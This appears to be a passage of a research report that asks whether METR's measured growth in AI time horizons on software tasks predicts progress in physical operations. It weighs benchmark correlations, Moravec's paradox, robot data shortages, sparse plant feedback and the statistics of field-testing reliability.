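# Do AI capability trends measured on software tasks carry over to physical operations?

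## The software trend and what it would mean for it to carry over

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a given probability (50% unless otherwise stated). METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 to track the progress of AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them run commands, read files and work through many steps. The longest horizon of any available system has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to roughly a working week in late 2026. The horizon's doubling time has become a standard reference point in arguments about how fast AI is advancing.

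Nearly all the tasks behind that curve come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Running a refinery, dispatching trucks or leading a repair crew is different work. Success depends on the state of physical things, and people may find out late, or never, how a decision turned out. Whether the curve is any guide to that work depends on how METR built it and on what "carry over" means, since the phrase covers several claims that need different evidence.

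### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts from 170 tasks that take people from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). In a mid-length one, the solver writes a program to convert data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples (56 minutes). One of the long ones is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours). All the tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly and cheaply.

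The researchers then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person does not change much. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Next, each agent tried each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a fail. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

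logit(p) = β · log₂(h/t)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the odds are even, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. On a one-hour task h/t is 4, log₂ of 4 is 2, the logit is 1.2, and the agent succeeds about 77% of the time. On a 16-hour task the logit is −1.2 and the success rate about 23%. The same curve gives a horizon for other probabilities. An 80% success rate has a logit of 1.39, which this agent reaches on tasks about five times shorter than its horizon, or some 48 minutes. That ratio is realistic: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times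 shorter than 50% horizons. (A 99% horizon is beyond what the existing tasks can measure.)

The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

When agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for four hours, which is a common misreading. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, though it is often misread as the odds on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group keeps its running results, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a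 task takes people therefore leaves much of its difficulty for an AI unexplained.

### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the best horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds at the start of that period, and its o3 model had a horizon of 110 minutes at the end.

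In January 2026 METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's announcement (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, while the old suite gives 165 days for the same period. So a little over half of the drop from 207 days to 131 came from looking only at recent years, and the rest came from changing the tasks and the setup used to run them.

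Models then began to exceed the range that the suite could measure reliably. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

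On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon at about a work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Both figures come from press coverage of the update, and the work week is best taken as an order of magnitude. The exponential trend has held, although models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

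Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in yearly growth. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 in a year if it doubles every 207 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Anyone applying the software trend to a power station has to choose one of these rates.

### How much weight the numbers bear

METR warns that its horizons are based on the times of people who came to each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of problems from METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This warning ought to matter more in a plant than in an office, because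 an operator with twenty years on the same unit is about as far from a newcomer as a worker can be. A horizon measured in newcomer hours overstates how much of that operator's day an AI could take on.

METR's tasks are also unusually clean. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but their success rose over time at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves. This is a small piece of evidence that a harder setting can lower agents' success without slowing their improvement. It comes only from software, though, and even messy programming tasks are very different from physical operations such as running a blast furnace.

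The horizon estimates are also very uncertain. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said it had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A handful of tasks can change the result. In a March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) dropped the tasks whose text is public, about 15% of the suite, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7. METR also estimates in that note that 80% of individual human attempts land within about a factor of three of a task's true length, so the human times used to measure task length are very noisy.

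The doubling time is much less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. If every human time in the suite were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the line on a logarithmic plot would shift upward without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this on METR's data in late November. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

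That test did not rule out one possible bias. If METR's more skilled people worked on its harder tasks, the lengths given for the long tasks are too short relative to the others, and an error that grows with task length does change the slope of the trend line. METR's January note also warns that most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

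Nguyen and Fithian (2026) show in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally large steps, even when the doubling time is steady. They re-analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in October 2026. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all the systems, that can rise or stay level but never fall. The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, a straight line fits well. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on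 METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores they tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that the straight line is not guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than the current ones.

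Extrapolating the trend is even less reliable. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and found that they match the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. So even if progress in some physical domain had matched progress in software perfectly up to now, the forecasts for both would still be uncertain.

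### What counts as a physical operation

In this report, physical operations are running plants, moving goods and making field decisions, where success depends on the state of physical things. For example, a refinery operator sees the product of a distillation column drifting out of specification and cuts the feed rate by 3%, then waits four hours for the laboratory result that shows whether this worked. A freight dispatcher learns that a bridge has closed and reassigns eleven trucks among forty deliveries. After a storm, the head of a power company's repair crew uses what the crew can see from the road to decide whether a damaged line is safe to switch back on.

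All three people make supervisory decisions. They choose a plan, a set-point (the target value a controller tries to hold), an order or a route, and other equipment or people carry it out. Low-level control is the moment-to-moment stream of commands that moves a motor, valve or vehicle. Automatic controllers have handled this in the refinery for decades. A driver does it on the road, and a technician does it by hand at the power line.

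A language model can receive the readings for a supervisory decision as text and return a set-point as text, much as it returns code, so there is at least an obvious way for the software trend to carry over to this kind of work. Low-level control requires rapid commands that respond to cameras and other sensors, and a system can be excellent at writing programs without being able to pick up a wrench. AI could therefore improve at one kind of control without improving at the other. For example, a refinery might get a very good AI supervisor but no robots, while a warehouse might get deft robot arms that follow a plan written by a person.

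Human time is also harder to use as a measure of task length for physical work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. By that rule, a twelve-hour night shift made up of sixty unrelated small corrections is sixty short tasks. It is a twelve-hour task only if the early corrections constrain the later ones. It is also unclear how to count waiting, since a furnace may take six hours to heat while the operator works for ten minutes, and METR's measure is meant to count labor. Nor is human time a good guide to how hard a task is for a robot. A person can thread a cable through a bracket in a few seconds, but a robot may find it much harder than that time suggests. Nguyen and Fithian think a scale of this type would be valuable in robotics, but they caution that human time may not be the best label for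 robotics tasks.

### Four things "carry over" can mean

S is the best software horizon at a given date, and P is the best horizon in some physical operation, assuming someone has measured it sensibly.

The strongest claim is transfer of level, meaning that the physical horizon equals the software horizon (P = S). An AI that can handle a 40-hour programming project could then handle 40 hours of planning for a plant shutdown. A single good measurement of both horizons at the same date can refute this. The claim already looks doubtful within digital work, since METR's January note puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

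Transfer of rate is weaker. It means that P = S/k, where P is the physical horizon, S is the software horizon and k is a constant. Physical capability then doubles as fast as software capability but starts from a lower level. If k is 64, the physical horizon is six doublings behind, or a little under two years at 3.6 months per doubling. Testing this requires running models from several dates on the same physical tasks and checking whether the ratio of the two horizons stays constant.

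A third possibility is that the physical trend follows the same path after a delay, so that P today equals S some fixed number of months ago. As long as software follows a perfect exponential, this is indistinguishable from transfer of rate, because dividing by 64 gives the same result as waiting six doublings. The two differ only when the software trend changes speed, which it has. With a delay of 24 months, the physical horizon is about 11 times shorter than the software horizon while software doubles every seven months. Once software has doubled every 3.6 months for two years, the gap is about 100-fold, and only then does the physical trend speed up. With a constant k, the gap would have stayed the same and both trends would have sped up together. The test is therefore whether the gap widened after software sped up.

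Finally, there may be no dependable link. P might stay flat, rise slowly, or jump because of better grippers and cheaper sensors, and S would not help predict which. This case is easy to miss because any two quantities that both grew between 2023 and 2026 will look correlated. A better test is to change only the language model and keep the robot, sensors and instructions fixed. If models with longer software horizons do no better at the physical job, then the two trends rose together by coincidence or for some other reason. Comparing models released at about the same time also helps, because it controls for release date.

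All of these tests share the problem of unequal steps. If a robot system's time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes while software's grows from 3 hours to 30 hours, both have grown tenfold, but the robot system may have improved much less than software, or much more. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, likewise treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the choice of tasks and human baseline. Reporting success rates on fixed tasks alongside the horizons would partly address the problem, because readers could see whether a doubling meant many more successes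 or hardly any.

The choice of people to time also matters, but more for some claims than for others. If the plant operators who set the human times are all three times faster than a newcomer, every physical horizon comes out three times shorter than it would with newcomers' times. That would invalidate a test of transfer of level and add a spurious delay of about one and a half doublings. It would not affect a test of transfer of rate, because the factor of three is absorbed into k.

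## Arguments for and against a common rate of progress

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. If one underlying ability produces this pattern, and software tasks are where people measure it best, then METR's curve tracks an ability that refineries and trucking companies could also use.

Software work and physical operations also require similar reasoning. A programmer hunting a bug guesses at the cause, picks a test that would distinguish it from the alternatives, and revises the guess. An operator working out why a pump has lost pressure does much the same, though with fewer tries and slower feedback. Rerouting trucks around a closed bridge and completing a week of programming are both planning problems with deadlines and constraints. If this argument holds, AI should improve at supervisory decisions at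 the same rate as at software tasks, with the constant k accounting for poor sensors and missing local knowledge. The prediction would be wrong if successive models stopped improving on a fixed set of plant or dispatch problems while their software horizons kept growing.

Progress in software can also improve machines, because a model that codes well can write controllers, build simulators and run the training of robot policies, the programs that turn sensor readings into movements. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), general-purpose agents operated simulated robot arms without demonstrations and performed almost as well as robot models trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that newer language models are generally better at controlling robots, though the gains are uneven when the models control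 the joints directly. This argument fits the delayed path best, because a better coding model leads to a better robot only after someone has built, trained and tested the robot. If coding ability surged for a long time and progress in robotics did not pick up afterward, that would count against the argument.

### The evidence for a common factor

The statistical evidence for the shared-ability argument is strong for digital tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why many scores move together, gives similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically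 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and a simple average of a model's other scores predicted about 77% of the variance in those four.

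Some of this correlation reflects timing, since even unrelated abilities look correlated if they improved over the same years. Zhu found that release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend cut the factor's share to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so it is unclear how much of the factor remains after accounting for release date. Individual pairs of benchmarks can also be nearly uncorrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, although the analysis required only five models per pair.

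Even a factor that survives the date correction could have two causes, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes as a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, there are many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. The paper slightly favors the contingent world because the second-largest pattern in the scores distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, roughly as one would expect if the company had concentrated on coding. Progress on software would carry over to industrial plants without extra investment in the deep world,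 but in the contingent world somebody would have to pay for the improvement, and plant operations may be a less profitable market than coding.

Hardly any of this data concerns physical work. The closest tests in Epoch's lists include computer-aided design and a video game about building factories. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) examines 51 models on 12 benchmarks that developers use to advertise physical ability. The main component of those scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with general capability, measured on nine unrelated benchmarks. However, the 12 benchmarks consist of questions about images and videos, plus two tests of pointing to the right spot in a picture. None of them measures whether a robot finishes a task, so the result shows only that general models get better at answering questions about the physical world.

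Software and physical capabilities could share a common factor and still improve at different rates. Suppose the horizon in some physical job grows as the cube root of the software horizon. Every model then ranks the same on both, giving a rank correlation of 1, but the physical horizon doubles only once for every three software doublings, or about every 11 months when the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The common factor is therefore evidence against there being no link, but it cannot distinguish between the other three meanings of "carry over". Undermining that evidence would require scoring models released within a few months of each other on real equipment and finding that their ranking is unrelated to general capability.

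### Moravec's paradox

The best-known reason to expect different rates is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined the senses and movement for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

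*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a more careful version of the argument. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, while the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. So the genome cannot contain what an adult knows. It can only specify the brain's architecture, learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and these are what evolution improves.

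Erdil then compares the brain with AI on computing power, data and algorithms. By age 30, a brain has performed the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Leading AI systems already used more computing power than that and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. Evolution should have produced its best algorithms for skills that are very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction, such as seeing, moving and grasping, but not for language and research, which are too recent.

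On this account, AI should automate software engineering and the abstract parts of science early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. Erdil's distinction rests on dexterity rather than on working in person, since teachers and pharmacists need little dexterity. The decisions of a refinery operator or a dispatcher look more like management, which Erdil places at least partly among the earlier tasks. The paradox is therefore an argument about low-level control, where it suggests that progress will either lag far behind software or have no dependable link to it. It leaves open whether supervisory decisions will improve at the same rate as software tasks. If robots matched a plumber's dexterity before AI could handle most office work, that would be strong evidence against the paradox.

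A capability that starts improving late may still improve quickly. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for tasks it cannot do at all. For example, a 2016 table of AI's important abilities had no entry for programming or question answering. A lack of progress in robot dexterity so far would therefore be only weak evidence against future progress.

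In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox itself. His main objection is that nobody has tested it. A test would compare how hard each task in a broad sample is for people and for AI. Researchers instead remember the interesting cases, where a task is easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They forget the many tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. This selection creates an apparent negative correlation even if none exists. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, where deep learning sharply improved performance around 2012 and 2013. Robotics could improve just as suddenly, which would surprise anyone who relies on it staying hard.

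The selection argument is strong against the paradox as a general law but weaker against Erdil's version, which proposes a mechanism and ranks occupations in advance. Erdil's version has a different weakness. Programming is recent in evolutionary terms and also has enormous amounts of training data, so AI's success at it cannot show which of the two mattered. Narayanan's reply supports none of the four meanings of "carry over". It removes one reason to expect robots to lag but gives no reason to expect them to keep pace. A strong negative correlation in a broad, unselected sample of tasks would refute his argument.

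### The shortage of robot data

Lack of data is a more concrete obstacle. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported at that time held about one year of data. Robots need video paired with the motion commands that produced it, and the internet has almost none.

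Each way of getting more robot training data has problems. People can steer robots by remote control and record the movements, but eight hours of this work produces only eight hours of data, as Goldberg told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Simulators can produce large amounts of data, and this works for walking, flying and backflips. Handling objects is much harder to simulate because it depends on friction and tiny deformations, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. This difficulty is one cause of the simulation gap, the loss of performance when a system moves from a simulator to the real world. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet reliably recover precise finger movements from it.

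The gap has narrowed since. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from the robotics company Generalist, reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Five months later, in April 2026, Generalist reported more than half a million hours, or about 57 years. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is still roughly 1,750 times larger. That ratio understates the shortage of robot data, because the data used for initial training comes from devices worn by people, and the company then adds about an hour of robot data for each task. It is also unclear whether an hour of handling objects is as useful for training as an hour of reading, or whether a robot needs 100,000 years of data.

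If data is the main limit, then progress in low-level control depends on how many people wear sensors and how many robots are at work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years from machines that sorted more than 100 million packages. This process does not depend on the software horizon, so the argument supports the view that the two trends have no dependable link. The trends could still look alike. Generalist's dataset nearly doubled in five months, close to the recent pace in software, but robots that improved at that rate would owe little or nothing to better coding models. The data argument would be seriously weakened if robots trained on a fixed dataset improved quickly just because their developers had better language models. It also has little bearing on a supervisor who chooses set-points but does not operate the valves directly.

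### Weak coupling and a possible threshold

In August 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, published *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*. It argues that robotics is only weakly coupled to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), but that the coupling could become strong above some threshold of capability.

The weak coupling comes from how developers build robot foundation models. These models are trained on many robot tasks and turn camera images and instructions into movements. Many contain a vision-language model that interprets the instruction and the scene, while other components plan and control the movements. Amelia Michael, who wrote the piece, notes that the vision-language model is often small and far behind the most capable models. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable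 numbers in a model), and Figure's Helix uses one with 7 billion. Once the vision-language model can reliably tell a cup from a plate, improving it does not necessarily help the robot pick up either.

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested almost directly whether more capable vision-language models make better robot controllers. They turned nine models into controllers in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters to each, and trained them all on the same robot data for each of three simulators. In one simulator, Calvin, models that were better at answering questions about images also made better controllers, but in the other two there was no apparent relationship. In one of those two, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, succeeded 60% of the time, while a model with 31 billion succeeded 45% of the time. Controllers with no vision-language pretraining did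 very badly in two of the simulators, so some general ability is necessary, but beyond a certain point more of it did not reliably help.

None of the nine was a frontier model, and the tests used no physical robots. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller comparison on real robots, in which larger vision-language models were not uniformly better and only one of the three tested ever folded a shirt. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) offers a likely reason. In unfamiliar simulated situations, robot models often formed sensible plans but failed to carry out the movements.

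Michael describes two ways this could change. In the first, frontier models control robots themselves. A humanoid needs hundreds to thousands of joint commands per second to stay upright, far too many for current language models. Michael therefore expects the models to start by making higher-level decisions and calling specialized policies for the movements. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks newer models may soon be competent at this, although dedicated systems still perform far better. Because the model would run in the cloud and treat the robot as a tool, one update could improve many kinds of robots at once, without new hardware. If this works, physical capability would start to follow frontier models closely, and a common rate of progress would become plausible for jobs whose movements existing policies can handle.

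The second route is for frontier models to transform how people train robots. They might build simulators that model friction accurately, extract movements from existing video, or invent training methods that need far less data. Each would reduce the need to close Goldberg's data gap by collecting robot data hour by hour. A robotics lab could then progress rapidly soon after the release of a sufficiently capable model, and forecasts based on the slow growth of robot data would be too low. In terms of the four meanings, this is a period with no dependable link followed by a jump, and it is unclear what would happen after that.

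Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives reasons to doubt the second route. Researchers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but they have to test a better robot in the real world, where trials are slow and failures are expensive. Better software also doesn't improve the hardware. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand on the market has 94 tactile sensors. A good counterargument, from a reader's comment under the article, is that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so a very capable AI should be able to as well. This suggests testing which jobs a skilled person can do by operating a given robot remotely. The robot's hardware is good enough for those jobs, and only the others have to wait for better hardware.

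Michael acknowledges that robots may need more real-world data, and that coding agents have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which might be evidence of this. Robot models might also become very good through the current approach before frontier models make much difference. A harder problem is that the argument does not say where the threshold lies, so its supporters can explain any year without a jump by saying that models are not yet capable enough. The individual steps are easier to check. If frontier models build much better simulators and the policies trained in them still fail at handling real objects, the simulation part of the second route is in doubt. The claim of weak coupling would be wrong if swapping a frontier model into an otherwise unchanged robot system regularly produced large gains.

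## What sparse feedback and high reliability do to a capability estimate

Supervisory decisions avoid most of the problems with dexterity and robot data, but feedback on them is often sparse, meaning that information about their outcomes is rare, late, noisy or hard to attribute to a particular decision. Sparse feedback makes an AI harder to train for this work and much harder to evaluate. Plants also need success rates far above the 50% at which METR measures its time horizons, and the length of task an AI can handle falls quickly as the required success rate rises.

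### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Every attempt at a programming problem can start from the same files, so differences in score come from what the model did.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says the environment for this kind of practice has to be resettable, allow many attempts and reward good ones. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. "Proportional" is loose, since verifiability has no unit, but it is plausible that more verifiable tasks are easier to train on. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training environment.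 A program can grade all of METR's tasks, so the software trend shows how fast AI improves where feedback is plentiful.

There is little direct evidence for Wei's law. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* (2026) had a language model rate METR's longer tasks on about 25 factors, including whether an agent can easily check its own score. The ratings explained almost none of the differences between four recent models' actual performance on a task and the performance their time horizons predicted. However, every task in that sample could be graded automatically, so the result is only weak evidence about tasks that nobody can grade quickly.

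A refinery fails all three of Karpathy's requirements. Nobody can restore a distillation column to an exact earlier state to try a different feed rate. If the plant trips (shuts down in an emergency) once a year, careful and careless operators both have perfect records in most weeks, so a training program would have no way to tell them apart. When an outcome does occur, it may follow hundreds of decisions that could have caused it. Averaging over many trials reduces noise, but twice as much noise requires four times as many trials for the same precision.

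Confounding is worse because more data does not remove it. Operators cut the feed when they sense trouble, so the plant's records show feed cuts shortly before trips. A model trained naively on these records would treat feed cuts as a cause of trips.

### When experience teaches and when it misleads

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Daniel Kahneman, who long studied the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who long studied the successes of firefighters and other experts, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning that what the expert can observe has a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

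An experienced fire commander judging whether a building will collapse usually meets both conditions, while a stock picker fails the first, which is having valid cues. Cues can be valid even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, skilled players get better at finding good bets even though they still lose hands. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, because professionals often feel sure of their long-term judgments even when feedback on them is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous."

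Plants mostly meet the first condition, because heat, pressure and flow follow stable laws. Whether they meet the second depends on the decision. An operator may make dozens of small temperature corrections a week and see the result of each within the hour, but face only two or three serious emergencies in a career. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. If AI learns similarly, its horizon for routine corrections could be far longer than its horizon for emergencies, and a single figure for "plant operation" would hide the difference.

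More experience does not always help. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. He was always right, because his own hands were spreading the disease. The paper calls a learning environment kind if the setting in which someone learns matches the setting in which they use what they learned, apart from random error, and wicked if the two differ systematically. In a wicked environment, a larger sample may not fix the mismatch.

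Software training is close to the kindest possible learning environment, because similar programs can score both the practice problems and the test. A plant can be a wicked one even though its physics is regular, because operators act on their own predictions. If an operator cuts the feed at every faint sign that liquid is backing up in a column, and the column never floods, the operator cannot tell whether the cuts prevented flooding or were unnecessary.

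Both papers are about people, and the analogy with AI is imperfect. A language model can read the manuals and accident reports of a thousand plants, and it can reason from chemistry instead of relying on intuition. It may also not need to be very good to match people, since they learn from the same poor feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, comparing experts' judgments with those of simple algorithms. The algorithms did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

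The main uncertainty in applying the software trend to plants is whether the skills models learn on checkable tasks also improve their decisions on uncheckable ones. If they do, the horizon for plant operations could plausibly double as fast as the one for software. If each domain needs its own practice, plants lack part of what drives software progress, and the horizon there should double more slowly.

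### What a field test costs

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI supervisor can halve a plant's trips, from one a year to one every two years. If trips occur independently and at a steady rate, the number of trips has a variance equal to its mean. When the company observes each policy for n plant-years, the difference between the two estimated rates therefore has a variance of (1 + 0.5)/n. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). To meet both standards, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

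n = 2.8² × (1 + 0.5) / 0.5² = 7.84 × 1.5 / 0.25 ≈ 47

So to detect a halving of trips, the company needs 47 plant-years with the AI and another 47 without it. With ten similar plants, five on each policy, the test takes more than nine years. Halving the trips is a large effect, and a smaller one would take more data to detect. For a drop from 1 trip a year to 0.8, the company would need about 350 plant-years for each policy.

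For comparison, METR says that the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate a new model should in theory take about a day, though in practice restarts and checks for cheating stretch this to at least one or two weeks. Even a company with 94 similar plants would need a year to run the trip test. At 3.6 months per doubling, the software horizon would double more than three times in that year, and the tested model would be long out of date. Measuring a trend would also require repeating the test for several generations of models. An AI supervisor could therefore be improving as fast as coding agents are without anyone being able to detect it in the trip counts.

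Showing that a system is very reliable takes many trials, even without comparing it to another. If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule of three holds because a system with a failure rate of 3/n would get through all n trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. Showing a failure rate under 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. At one major decision per 12-hour shift, 3,000 trials take just over four years. The trials also have to include the conditions that matter, because 3,000 calm nights of successful dispatch are little evidence of how a system would handle an ice storm.

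### From 50% to 99%

METR notes that some tasks are not worth automating below a 98% success rate, and Ho (2025) suggests in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that real-world tasks often need 95% or more. Even 99% can be too low. If a night shift consists of sixty unrelated corrections and the AI gets each right 99% of the time, only 55% of shifts pass without an error, though many of the errors will be easy to undo.

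METR's logistic curve gives one way to convert a 50% horizon into a stricter one. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

t_p = h · 2^(−logit(p)/β)

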